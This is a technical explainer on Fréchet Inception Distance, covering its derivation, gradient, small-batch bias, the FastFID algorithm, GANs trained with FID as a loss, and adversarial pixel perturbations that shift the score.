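# Training image generators by backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance

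## What FID measures and how a gradient passes through it

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores an image generator by comparing a large set of its images with a large set of real ones. The result is a single number, and lower is better. Researchers have used FID since 2017 to rank generators, most often on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. An image generator is a neural network that learns from real pictures to turn random noise into new ones. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network called the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it over many steps.

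FID compares the two sets of images using Inception-v3, a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Before it outputs a class label, the network reduces each image to a list of 2,048 numbers, called its features. Images with similar content tend to get similar features, so FID compares the sets in this feature space. Comparing them pixel by pixel would not work, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes almost every pixel but leaves the photograph looking the same.

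FID was designed for evaluation, but every step of its calculation is differentiable. One can therefore compute how a slight change to any pixel of any generated image would affect the score, and an optimiser can use these gradients to lower the score directly. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, 2020) trained GANs this way, and *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) did so at a much larger scale. Whether the images improve as the score falls depends on what goes into the score, so the calculation comes first.

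### From images to a score

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to judge the GANs they were training. To compute it, one resizes each real image to 299×299 pixels and runs it through Inception-v3 as far as the last pooling layer, where the 2,048 features come out. The usual settings, which *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) lists, are bilinear resizing and pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Averaging the features over all the real images gives a mean vector μr with 2,048 entries. A covariance matrix Σr then records how much each feature varies from image to image and how much each pair of features varies together. It has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, and about 2.1 million of its entries are distinct. These are the reference statistics, which one computes once and reuses. The same steps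 on generated images give μg and Σg, and the score is

FID = ‖μg − μr‖² + tr(Σg + Σr − 2(ΣgΣr)^½)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The trace term compares the two covariances and is zero when they are equal. With a single feature instead of 2,048, the formula reduces to (μg − μr)² + (σg − σr)², where σ is a standard deviation.

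The formula is the exact squared Fréchet distance (also called the Wasserstein-2 distance) between two Gaussians. It gives the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Inception features do not follow a Gaussian exactly, but Heusel and colleagues assumed one because the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. They used only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons".

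Their evidence that FID tracks image quality came from damaging photographs of faces. They added noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and salt-and-pepper speckle, and in a sixth test they mixed in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in all six tests. The older Inception Score, which rewards images that Inception classifies confidently and that spread over many classes, fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. This is good evidence about those six kinds of damage, but none of them came from a search for images with a low FID, which is what training on FID amounts to.

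### Why evaluations use tens of thousands of images

Heusel and colleagues computed their statistics from 50,000 generated images, and their code used 10,000 by default for checks during training. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, found both sample sizes in use in papers of the time. The sets are this large because FID comes out too high when the sample is small, even for a perfect generator. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared the Inception features of two separate sets of real images from CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs, so the true distance was zero. The score was 24.3 with 2,000 images on each side and 1.99 with 25,000.

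The excess arises because a sample never reproduces the true mean and covariance exactly. Any error in them tends to separate the two Gaussians, and since a distance cannot be negative, errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Chong and Forsyth showed that the excess is about K/N, where N is the number of generated images and K is a constant that depends on the generator. Using the same N for two generators therefore does not make the comparison fair. When they separately trained two GANs with the same architecture, the GANs' ranking by FID changed with N.

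In high dimensions, the excess can be much larger than the random scatter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that for Gaussian features with d dimensions and n samples, the excess can grow as d²/n, while the variance is only of order d/n once n exceeds d. The usual estimate can therefore be too high almost every time. In one of their simulations, with 5,000 dimensions and 100,000 samples, the true distance was 5 and the usual estimate averaged 37.9, with a standard deviation of 0.014 over 50 repetitions. Inception has fewer dimensions and its features are less extreme than in that test case, but the effect also appears with real generators. For the GAN StyleGAN-XL, the usual estimate was still noticeably above the corrected ones at 300,000 images.

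To correct for the effect of sample size, Chong and Forsyth computed FID at several sample sizes N, plotted it against 1/N, where it falls on a nearly straight line, and extrapolated to 1/N = 0. Chen, Li and colleagues refined this method and also devised an estimator that needs the fewest samples theoretically possible, up to a constant factor. Most papers still report the uncorrected score from 50,000 images, and most experiments with FID as a training target try to lower that score.

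Real images do not score zero either, because of the excess and because any two sets of photographs differ a little. Yang and colleagues scored the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs against the statistics of the training photographs and got an FID of 1.68. This real-image baseline is the natural comparison for a generator's score.

### The gradient for one generated image

Suppose a batch contains m generated images, and let z be the feature vector of one of them. If z shifts by a tiny amount dz and everything else stays fixed, the mean μg moves by dz/m, so the first term of the formula changes by (2/m)(μg − μr)·dz.

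The covariance changes too. Write u = z − μg for the image's deviation from the batch mean. If one computes the covariance by dividing by m, it changes by (1/m)(dz uᵀ + u dzᵀ), and its trace therefore by (2/m) u·dz. That leaves the square root. The trace of (ΣgΣr)^½ equals the trace of M^½, where M = Σr^½ΣgΣr^½, and a small change dM alters the trace of M^½ by ½ tr(M^(−½) dM). Working this through, the term −2 tr(ΣgΣr)^½ changes by −(2/m)(Bu)·dz, with

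B = Σr^½(Σr^½ΣgΣr^½)^(−½)Σr^½

Adding the pieces gives the gradient of FID with respect to one feature vector:

∂FID/∂z = (2/m)[(μg − μr) + (I − B)(z − μg)]

*Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (Erbach, Narnhofer et al., 2026) calculates the first-order change in FID from adding an image with features z to the generated set. Differentiating that expression with respect to z and multiplying by 1/m, the image's share of the batch, also yields the formula above.

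The part with μg − μr shifts every image in the batch by the same amount. The part with I − B depends on where the image lies. B equals the identity matrix I exactly when the two covariances are equal, which makes this part zero. Otherwise, this part pulls outlying images in where the generated features are too spread out and pushes them out where the features are not spread out enough.

The bracket equals z − t, where t = μr + B(z − μg). The map from z to t turns the generated Gaussian into the real Gaussian with the least total movement, so a step down the gradient moves each feature vector straight towards its own target t. The target depends on the whole batch through μg and B, and on the real images only through their mean and covariance, so the gradient does not push a generated image to match any particular real photograph.

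As an example with one feature, let the real feature follow the normal distribution N(0, 1) and the generated feature follow N(1, 4), where the second parameter is the variance. The standard deviations are 1 and 2, so FID is (1 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. B is σr/σg = ½, and the gradient with respect to a generated feature z is (2/m)[1 + ½(z − 1)].

| Feature z | Part from the mean | Part from the spread | Gradient | Target t |
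| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4/m | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/m | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | −2/m | −2 |

An image at z = 3 gets the strongest push to the left, because the wrong mean and the excess spread both push it that way. At z = 1, the middle of the generated distribution, only the error in the mean has an effect. At z = −1 the two effects cancel, and the image stays where it is. At z = −3 the excess spread has a larger effect than the wrong mean, so the image moves right even though the generated distribution as a whole has to move left.

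### From the feature to the pixels and the weights

The gradient so far has 2,048 numbers for each image, one per feature. Inception's layers and the resizing step before them are differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels as Jᵀ multiplied by the feature gradient, where J is the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel. Automatic differentiation computes this product without constructing J in full, by passing the feature gradient backwards through the network layer by layer. The result is one number for each colour value of each pixel.

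An optimiser can use the pixel gradients to change the images directly. If the images come from a generator, the backward pass can continue through the generator to its weights, summing the contributions of all m images. Inception's weights stay fixed throughout. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj point out that the usual software libraries compute all these gradients automatically once the score is written in code. They contributed a faster algorithm for computing the trace of the matrix square root, which otherwise took about ten seconds per evaluation on their machine.

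The pixel gradient gives the change to an image that improves the score fastest through its 2,048 features. A person may or may not notice that change, because no step in the chain measures how the image looks.

The backward pass also needs a lot of memory. Most laboratories cannot pass gradients through 50,000 images at every training step, so training uses batches of perhaps 64 to 1,024. The obvious shortcut is to minimise the FID computed on the batch alone.

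### Why a small batch gives the wrong target

One feature is enough to see the problem. Suppose the real and generated features are both normal with the same mean, and the generated standard deviation σg is free to vary. Draw m generated values, compute their mean and standard deviation (dividing by m − 1, as is usual), and score them against the true real statistics. The batch mean misses the true mean by a random amount whose average square is σg²/m. The batch variance is σg² on average, and the batch standard deviation is c4·σg on average, where c4 is a factor slightly below 1 because sample standard deviations are too small on average. The expected batch score is therefore

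σg²(1 + 1/m) + σr² − 2·c4·σg·σr

This is smallest at σg = σr·c4/(1 + 1/m), which is below σr. For m = 2, c4 is 0.80 and the best σg is 0.53σr. With σr = 1, a perfect generator gets an expected batch score of 0.90, and a generator with about half the correct spread gets 0.58, so an optimiser that minimises the batch score will make the generator's output too uniform. The best spread is 0.88σr at m = 10 and 0.99σr at m = 128, so with a single feature the problem quickly becomes negligible as m grows.

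Averaging over many batches does not remove this error, because the formula above is already an average. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that if the error in an estimated distance changes with the generator's parameters, the gradients of the estimate are also wrong on average. Chong and Forsyth's K is an error of this kind.

With 2,048 features the problem is much worse. The deviations of m feature vectors from their own mean span at most m − 1 directions, so the covariance of a batch has rank at most m − 1. A batch of 128 images therefore has no spread in at least 1,921 directions, however varied the generator's output is. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the real features are independent and each has variance 1. Every direction without spread then adds 1 to the score, so no batch of 128 can score below 1,921, even if it comes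 from a perfect generator. Among generators whose features are also independent and equally spread, the one with the lowest expected batch score has a standard deviation of at most 0.25, when the correct value is 1. For batches of 1,024 the limit is 0.71. For 50,000 images the standard deviation that minimises the expected score is within about half a percent of the correct value.

Real Inception features vary far more in some directions than in others, so those figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict what happens to an actual generator. The matrix B contains an inverse square root, which does not exist when the covariance matrix has directions with zero variance. Implementations then have to substitute a pseudoinverse that leaves those directions out, as Erbach and colleagues do in their code.

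The experimental evidence on batch-only training is mixed. Yang and colleagues took a generator with an FID of 3.31 and trained it further on the Fréchet distance of each batch of 1,024 images, and its FID rose to 3.84. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj used batches of only 128 in 2020 and found that FID measured on 10,000 images fell in all their experiments. Their GANs started with much higher scores and were still trained on the discriminator's loss as well as FID, which may explain the difference. Minimizing the batch distance leads toward a somewhat wrong optimum. Moving toward it may still improve a generator that starts far away, but one at 3.31 may be close enough for the error to dominate. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it fits another result from Yang and colleagues. When they computed the score over about 50,000 recent images and sent gradients only through the current batch,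 the same generator's FID fell well below its starting point.

### Two ways for the score to fall without better images

A larger population corrects the optimiser's target, but reaching that target does not guarantee better-looking images. An exploitable direction is a change to images or features that lowers the score without making the images look better. Such directions can arise at two places in the calculation.

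One is the step from pixels to features. Inception reduces an input image of 268,203 numbers (299×299 pixels with three colour values each) to 2,048. Many very different inputs must therefore have nearly the same features, and nothing ensures that all of them look like photographs. Conversely, a change to the pixels too small to notice can move the features a long way. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and find it by gradient descent on the pixels, which is the same procedure as training images on FID. Before anyone had trained a generator on FID, Bińkowski and colleagues wrote that methods that train a generator against a fixed representation struggle partly because such representations "can easily be tricked". A GAN's discriminator keeps learning, so it can learn to detect a trick after the generator has found it, but Inception stays fixed and cannot.

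FID also loses information when it reduces features to a mean and a covariance. Suppose half of the generated features are +1 and half are −1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so their FID against N(0, 1) is 0, even though real features are most common near 0 and the generator never produces one there. The gradient is also zero, since the means agree and B is 1, so training on FID would not change this generator.

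The example generalises. Chen's *What FID Hides* proves that for every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between them is zero. Chen also built an artificial set of features that formed two clusters but had the same mean and covariance as the Inception features of real CIFAR images. With 2,000 samples, the artificial set scored 24.5 and held-out real features scored 24.3. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99, so more samples did not help FID separate them. A statistical test sensitive to more than the mean and covariance distinguished the two sets in all 20 repetitions at 2,000 samples. The artificial features did not come from images, but Chen also optimised the pixels of noise images until they scored better than real photographs did.

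The two problems need different fixes. Replacing Inception with another network changes which images can produce a misleadingly good FID, and may make them harder to find. But FID still couldn't distinguish distributions with the same mean and covariance, which exist in every feature space. A score that compared whole distributions of Inception features would detect the two clusters at ±1, but not the difference between two pictures with the same features.

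### How much a reported FID varies by chance

Judging whether any of these experiments lowered FID also requires knowing how much the score varies without any substantive change. Drawing a new set of 50,000 images from the same generator changes the score only slightly. Chong and Forsyth scored several GANs 50 times each and found standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06, on scores between 4 and 15.

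Retraining the generator changes FID more than redrawing images does. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a diffusion-type model, on ImageNet with the same recipe and different random seeds, and scored each copy on ten sets of images. The average FID was 34.74, and the 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Redrawing images from one copy gave a standard deviation of 0.137, about 0.4% of the score, while retraining gave 0.438, about 1.3%. Most of the spread came from the random starting weights, the random order of the training images, and above all the random noise that this type of model adds to its training images at every step. When they fixed all three, only tiny differences in multi-processor arithmetic remained, and the standard deviation between runs dropped to 0.047.

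Larger models and longer training did not reduce the relative spread, which mostly stayed between 1% and 2% of the score across four model sizes. Guidance strength is a setting that makes images conform more closely to their class label. Tuning it separately for every run lowered the small model's average FID to 7.42 and the relative spread to 0.67%. Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2%, or 0.04 at an FID of 2, as inconclusive unless one has trained several copies. This threshold comes from one model family on one dataset, and nobody has measured the spread at FIDs below 1, where the lowest scores in the 2026 work on FID as a loss fall. It is still a useful first check. A fall from 3.31 to 3.0 is far above the threshold, while a difference between 0.77 and 0.76 is below it.

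## Training GANs with FID added to the loss

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added FID to the loss of several GANs in the 2021 revision of their paper, but researchers had been training generators to match the mean and covariance of network features since at least 2017. The earlier methods differ mainly in where the features came from, which helps explain the results when Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed the discriminator.

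### Earlier generators trained on feature statistics

*McGan* (Mroueh, Sercu and Goel, 2017) trains the discriminator to learn features whose means and covariances differ as much as possible between real and generated images, while the generator changes its images to make these statistics match. Training was stable, and the paper claimed only that its images were comparable to those of other GANs.

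Doan, Manchanda and colleagues (2020) used a loss closer to FID in *Image Generation Via Minimizing Fréchet Distance in Discriminator Feature Space*. Their Fréchet-GAN trains its discriminator in the ordinary way and trains the generator on the Fréchet distance between the two sets of discriminator features. On CIFAR-10 it got an FID of 24.64, slightly worse than the best of four other GANs with the same architecture (23.56). On photographs of bedrooms it got 16.34, and the next best got 26.97. Unlike FID's features, the features in both methods keep changing during training.

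dos Santos, Mroueh and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Implicit Generative Models by Matching Perceptual Features*, did without a discriminator. They took two networks pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, VGG19 and ResNet18, kept them fixed, and trained a generator to match the mean and variance of about 850,000 features from all their convolutional layers. They ignored the covariances between features because the matrices would have been too large. Their best generator got an FID of 13.5 on CIFAR-10. Inception took no part in the training, so this score comes from a held-out feature space, meaning one used to evaluate the generator but not to train it.

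The choice of features made a large difference to that result. The FID was 114.8 with features from a single layer of VGG19 and 20.8 with features from all 16 layers. Dos Santos and colleagues also tried a VGG19 network trained to compress and reconstruct images instead of classifying them. It supplied the same number of features as the classifier's 16 layers, but the FID was 57.2.

Using FID as a loss resembles this last method, since Inception is also fixed. FID uses only the 2,048 features of one layer, but it includes their covariances, which made it slow to compute.

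### How FastFID avoids the large matrix square root

The slow part of computing FID is the trace of (ΣgΣr)^½. The standard code computes the full 2,048×2,048 square root and then adds up its diagonal, which takes time proportional to d³, where d is the number of features. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj suspected that this slowness was the main reason nobody had used FID as a loss. Their algorithm, FastFID, gets the trace without computing the square root, using the fact that a training batch has far fewer images than Inception has features.

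1. Subtract the batch mean from each of the m generated feature vectors, divide by √(m−1), and place the results side by side as the columns of a matrix C. This matrix has 2,048 rows and m columns, and the batch covariance is Σg = CCᵀ.
2. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of the square root are the square roots of the original eigenvalues. The trace therefore equals the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of CCᵀΣr.
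3. If AB and BA are both square matrices, they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. With A = C and B = CᵀΣr, this means that CCᵀΣr has the same nonzero eigenvalues as M = CᵀΣrC, which has only m rows and m columns.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of M and add up the square roots of m−1 of them.

The sum leaves out one eigenvalue because the columns of C add up to zero, which forces one eigenvalue of M to be zero. This also avoids a problem in the backward pass, since the square root has infinite slope at zero.

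In a small example with three features and two generated images, the real covariance Σr is diagonal with entries 9, 4 and 1, and the images have features (3, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). They deviate from their mean by (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so the only nonzero entry of Σg is 2 and the only nonzero entry of ΣgΣr is 18. The trace of the square root of ΣgΣr is therefore √18, about 4.24. FastFID instead computes the 2×2 matrix M with rows (9, −9) and (−9, 9). Its eigenvalues are 18 and 0, and their square roots also sum to √18. With 2,048 features and two images, M would still be 2×2.

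If one computes Σr in advance, constructing M takes O(d²m) time and finding its eigenvalues takes O(m³), for a total of O(d²m + m³) instead of O(d³). With d = 2,048 and m = 128, d²m is a sixteenth of d³ and m³ is negligible.

One FID computation with 128 generated images took 12.15 seconds with the standard code and 0.23 seconds with FastFID, a speedup of about 53 times. Most of the 0.23 seconds went to running Inception on the images. The standard routine also does more arithmetic per matrix entry than a plain matrix product and runs on the CPU, which probably explains why the speedup was larger than sixteenfold.

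The speed-up shrinks as the batch grows. In the lecture slides *Fast Fréchet Inception Distance*, Hvilshøj (2021) reported that the whole computation was 497 times faster for 8 images and 29 times faster for 256.

Over a million training steps, the difference comes to about 130 days. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj acknowledged that the standard code was a weak baseline. An existing TensorFlow implementation already computed the trace from eigenvalues, though of full-sized matrices. Compared with that approach, FastFID saves only about 13 days per million steps.

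FastFID was also more accurate in the 32-bit arithmetic usually used to train neural networks. In a test with a known answer of 259,586, the standard routine was off by 565 and FastFID by 0.016. The standard routine normally uses 64 bits, which makes its error negligible.

*Fast Fréchet Inception Distance* (Mathiasen, 2020), the paper's first version, proposed the algorithm for scoring generators during training and for constructing adversarial perturbations. The 2021 revision is mostly about training GANs.

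### Combining FID with the discriminator's loss

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj trained each generator on the sum of its usual loss from the discriminator and the FID between a batch of 128 generated images and the whole training set. Using the whole training set adds almost no computation, because its statistics need computing only once. It also removes the random variation from drawing a new batch of real images at every step.

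When FID was added to the loss without rescaling, its gradients were up to 50 times as large as the others, and training broke down. The discriminator loss was usually between −10 and 10, while the FID of 128 images was typically between 0 and 500. The authors therefore rescaled the FID term at every step to the size of the discriminator loss, treating the scaling factor as a constant so that no gradient passed through it. For example, if the discriminator loss is 2 and the batch FID is 200, the factor is 0.01. The factor rises as FID falls, which keeps the FID term from shrinking relative to the discriminator loss as the generator improves. One of the GANs, SAGAN, was still unstable after rescaling, and halving its FID term helped.

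Heusel and colleagues recommended using at least 10,000 images to evaluate FID. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj concluded that batches of 128 were enough for training, because adding FID to the loss at that batch size lowered FID in every experiment. This held for the GANs they tested, but not for the much stronger generator that Yang and colleagues later trained on the Fréchet distance computed from single batches.

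Mathiasen and Hvilshøj reported FID against separate validation images because the loss used the training images. This was not standard practice. Heusel and colleagues had published reference statistics from training images for some datasets and validation images for others, so papers differed in which they used.

A validation score is a fairly weak safeguard here. It would reveal a generator that had fitted peculiarities of the training statistics, but the loss contains only the mean and covariance of the training features, which in a large dataset differ little from those of the validation images. The validation score also uses the same formula and the same kind of network, so a generator that exploited a direction in Inception's features would lower both scores.

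### Lower FID in three GANs

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj trained open-source implementations of three GANs with and without FID in the loss, three times each way. DCGAN is a convolutional GAN from 2016. SNGAN, from 2018, limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, which makes training more stable. SAGAN, from 2019, adds attention layers that connect distant parts of an image. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and ImageNet.

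| GAN and dataset | Training steps | FID without FID loss | FID with FID loss | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNGAN, CIFAR-10 | 301,070 | 21.81 ± 0.73 | 11.48 ± 0.22 | 47% |
| DCGAN, CelebA at 64×64 | 100,264 | 15.67 ± 1.38 | 11.03 ± 0.43 | 30% |
| SAGAN, ImageNet at 128×128 | 100,001 | 129.48 ± 2.38 | 97.64 ± 4.33 | 25% |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs. Three runs are few, but every gap is more than three times the larger of its two standard deviations, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. To check that the gains did not depend on one implementation of Inception, FID for DCGAN was also computed with a different one, and it fell there too.

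The SAGAN result is weak evidence about how adding FID would affect a well-trained model. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj trained SAGAN for 100,000 steps, compared with one million in the original work, and an FID of 97.64 is still very poor. Adding FID may have helped mainly because the generator was early in training.

With FID in its loss, SNGAN scored better on CIFAR-10 than two newer GANs with improved architectures and training, SAGAN, which had an FID of 13.4, and its larger successor BigGAN, which had 14.73. The best published score was 7.01. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj found it interesting that such a small change was enough. But because only SNGAN was trained to lower FID, the comparison cannot show which generator makes better pictures. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj printed eight sample images from each run, but they neither asked people to compare the images nor scored them in a held-out feature space,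 as dos Santos and colleagues in effect had.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj saw that their method would make FID tables harder to interpret. To keep later comparisons fair, they asked researchers to mark every model whose training explicitly optimised FID, for instance by writing FID as a subscript after the model's name.

### Artifacts without a discriminator

They also tried Glow, a generator that has no discriminator. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network whose steps are all invertible, so one can compute the probability density it assigns to any image and train it to assign high density to real photographs. Flows sometimes have poor FIDs, so Mathiasen and Hvilshøj trained Glow on FID together with its usual likelihood loss. Its images developed artifacts that they called "unrealistic".

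Their GANs had shown no such artifacts. The authors hypothesised that a discriminator learns to detect them and penalises the generator for producing them. If so, removing the discriminator should cause artifacts. They trained SNGAN with FID as before and removed the discriminator after 1,000 steps, and artifacts appeared.

The prediction came true, but a simpler hypothesis could also explain the result. The generator had learned very little when the discriminator was removed, after 1,000 of about 300,000 steps. From then on its only loss was the FID of 128 images at a time, and even minimising that perfectly would not produce the right distribution. The generator might therefore have produced bad images even if discriminators were not especially good at catching artifacts. Removing the discriminator near the end of training would have been more informative.

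Glow still produced artifacts even though it kept a second loss, the likelihood loss, throughout training. That loss measures how much density a flow assigns to real photographs, which can be high even when some of the flow's own samples look strange. A discriminator's loss, by contrast, depends directly on the generated images.

Doan and colleagues had made a related argument after training a generator without a discriminator, by matching the raw pixels of handwritten digits. The digits came out too smooth, and the researchers conjectured that this was because there was no discriminator to penalise smooth but unrealistic digits. Similarly, *AdvFD* (2026) reports that generators trained on fixed networks can over-optimise those networks' statistics while improving much more slowly in held-out feature spaces. Its proposed remedy includes a component that keeps learning along with the generator.

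Dos Santos and colleagues provide the main evidence that a generator can do without a discriminator. They used fixed networks and no discriminator at any stage, and their generator still reached an FID of 13.5, measured with Inception, a network it had not trained on. Their loss covered features from every convolutional layer, including early ones that respond to edges and textures, whereas FID uses only Inception's last pooling layer. A discriminator is probably unnecessary if the fixed loss constrains enough features at enough levels of detail. The two papers used different generators and training methods, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

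### Beaks, ears and second heads

In the SNGAN test, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed the discriminator when the generator had barely started training. They also tried this with a generator that could already make recognisable pictures, a BigGAN pretrained for 100,000 iterations. They discarded its discriminator and continued training the generator on FID alone, so any change in the images would be due to FID. They wanted to know whether the generator would lower its FID by improving the pictures or by altering a few pixels, as an adversarial perturbation does.

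All 64 images followed during training changed perceptibly. Of the two discussed in detail, one showed a bird without a beak, and in every repetition of the experiment the generator added something like a beak. The other showed a dog without a head, and every repetition added features such as ears, eyes or a head. Some of these dogs ended up with two heads.

The paper concludes that lowering FID can improve images in some cases, but that it remains unclear when. The examples support this claim, but they don't show how often the images improved, because the paper doesn't count how many of the 64 got better or worse. Even when an image visibly changes, training may still be exploiting FID, since the same image can gain a beak and also change in ways that lower the score without making it look better.

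The set-up also limits what the test can show. To keep training stable, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj fixed the latent vectors, the random inputs that the generator turns into images, and trained only the generator's first two layers. The generator therefore only has to improve one particular set of pictures, and it might not produce the same beaks and heads from new inputs. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj pointed out that fixed inputs also make it easier to fool FID.

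Training only two layers probably has the opposite effect. The later layers, which add fine detail, kept their weights from adversarial training. The generator could rearrange things BigGAN could already generate, but had little freedom to produce new pixel patterns. This may be why the BigGAN images remained recognisable when the SNGAN images did not.

Memory also limited training, which ran on a single GPU and accumulated gradients over ten batches of 100 images to imitate a batch of 1,000. If FID was computed separately for each small batch, as in ordinary gradient accumulation, the loss was the average of ten scores from 100 images each and kept the error that comes with small batches.

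### Why a dog can get a second head

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj explained the extra heads using the mean and covariance terms of the FID formula. Suppose one Inception feature responds to heads, so that its mean over a set of images is the average number of heads. If generated images have fewer heads on average than real ones, adding heads lowers the mean term, perhaps even when the new head goes on a dog that already has one. The covariance of a head feature and an eye feature measures whether heads and eyes tend to appear together. Lowering FID should therefore make features appear, and appear together, as they do in the training images. They suggested that this is why training on FID can improve images.

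Second heads change how much the number of heads varies from image to image, and in some cases the covariance term encourages this change instead of preventing it. Suppose that 10% of real photographs show no head, 80% show one, and 10% show two because there are two dogs in the picture. The number of heads then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.447. Suppose also that a generator never draws two dogs, and that 20% of its images have no head and 80% have one. For this single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

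| Generated images | No head | One head | Two heads | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Half of the headless dogs get a head | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.032 |
| As many dogs with one head get a second | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.018 |
| Both changes | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 |

Giving some generated dogs a second head lowers the score more than repairing headless dogs does. Both changes raise the mean by the same amount, but repairing headless dogs makes the images too uniform, while second heads add some of the variation that the real photographs get from pairs of dogs. The score reaches zero when a tenth of the generated dogs have two heads.

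The gradient has the same bias. At the start, B is 0.447/0.4, or 1.118. Without the common factor 2/m, the push towards more heads is 0.224 for a dog that already has a head and 0.106 for a headless one.

The example treats Inception features as clean counts of heads, but many real features respond to large parts of a picture, so the network may register some impossible anatomy. However, Inception's last pooling step averages each feature over all positions in the image, which discards most of the information about where things are. FID then averages over the whole set of images. Neither average measures whether a particular dog has the right number of heads.

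Later work supports the idea that FID depends heavily on such counts. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) found that matching how often Inception's top predicted classes occur in the generated and real sets can substantially lower FID without improving the images.

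## Small pixel changes that move the score

When Mathiasen and Hvilshøj trained GANs on FID, images could change only through the generator's weights, and the changes were visible, such as a beak or a second head. An optimiser that works directly on the pixels can adjust each one slightly and move the score a long way while the picture looks the same. Most published attacks of this kind worsen the score of good images, which shows that FID is fragile. Attacks that lower FID without improving the images show that people can game it, and they are more relevant to training, which also pushes FID down.

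### Real faces with an FID of 9,901

The first version of the FastFID paper, from 2020, contained what Mathiasen and Hvilshøj believed were the first adversarial examples against FID, though others had already created them for the Inception Score. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took 64 photographs from CelebA and used gradient ascent on the pixels to increase the batch's FID. They clipped pixel values to the valid range but did not otherwise limit the size of the change.

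After 200 steps the photographs still looked like real faces, but their FID was 9,901. A set of 64 random-noise images scored 463.9, so by this measure the faces were about 21 times further from real photographs than the noise was. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj computed the 9,901 against 10,000 validation images that the optimiser had not used. The score against the 190,000 training images was nearly identical throughout, so the attack did not depend on quirks of the reference statistics.

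Using the same method to lower FID, starting from random noise, produced images that still looked like noise but scored far better. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj warned that someone could train a competitive generator and then fine-tune it on FID to reach a record score. Yang and colleagues openly took these two steps in 2026.

### Attacks with a limit on every pixel

In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) changed each pixel value by at most ε, which they set to 0.005 or 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, a change people do not notice.

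They attacked each photograph separately. To raise FID, they looked for the change δ that moved the image's features f as far as possible from where they started:

maximise ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

They solved this with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels to increase the distance and then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. The search starts from a random δ because with no change the distance is at its minimum of zero and there is no useful gradient.

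Attacking the Inception Score requires a different objective. The score is the exponential of the average divergence between Inception's class probabilities for each image and its average class probabilities over the whole set. If Inception assigns equal probability to every class for every image, the divergence is zero and the score is 1, its minimum. The attack therefore repeatedly lowers the probability of whichever class is currently most probable, which flattens the probabilities.

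| Pixel limit ε | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (original photographs) | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 2.62 | 142.45 | 3.08 | 3,013.33 |
| 0.01 | 2.50 | 473.19 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 |

Every attack in the table made the score worse. The starting FIDs are zero because Alfarra and colleagues compared each set of photographs with itself, so the entire increase comes from the perturbation. Even at the smaller perturbation limit, the Inception Score of real ImageNet photographs fell almost to the minimum.

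### Why such small changes add up

The effects add up over pixels first. For small changes, a feature responds roughly linearly, so its movement is a sum of one contribution per pixel value. A 224×224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 of these values. Under random noise most contributions cancel, but an attacker chooses the sign of each change so that they all push the feature the same way. If every pixel value mattered equally, the attacker's changes would move the feature about 390 times (roughly the square root of 150,528) as far as typical random noise of the same size. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, which may be why the same limit on pixel changes raised their FID much less.

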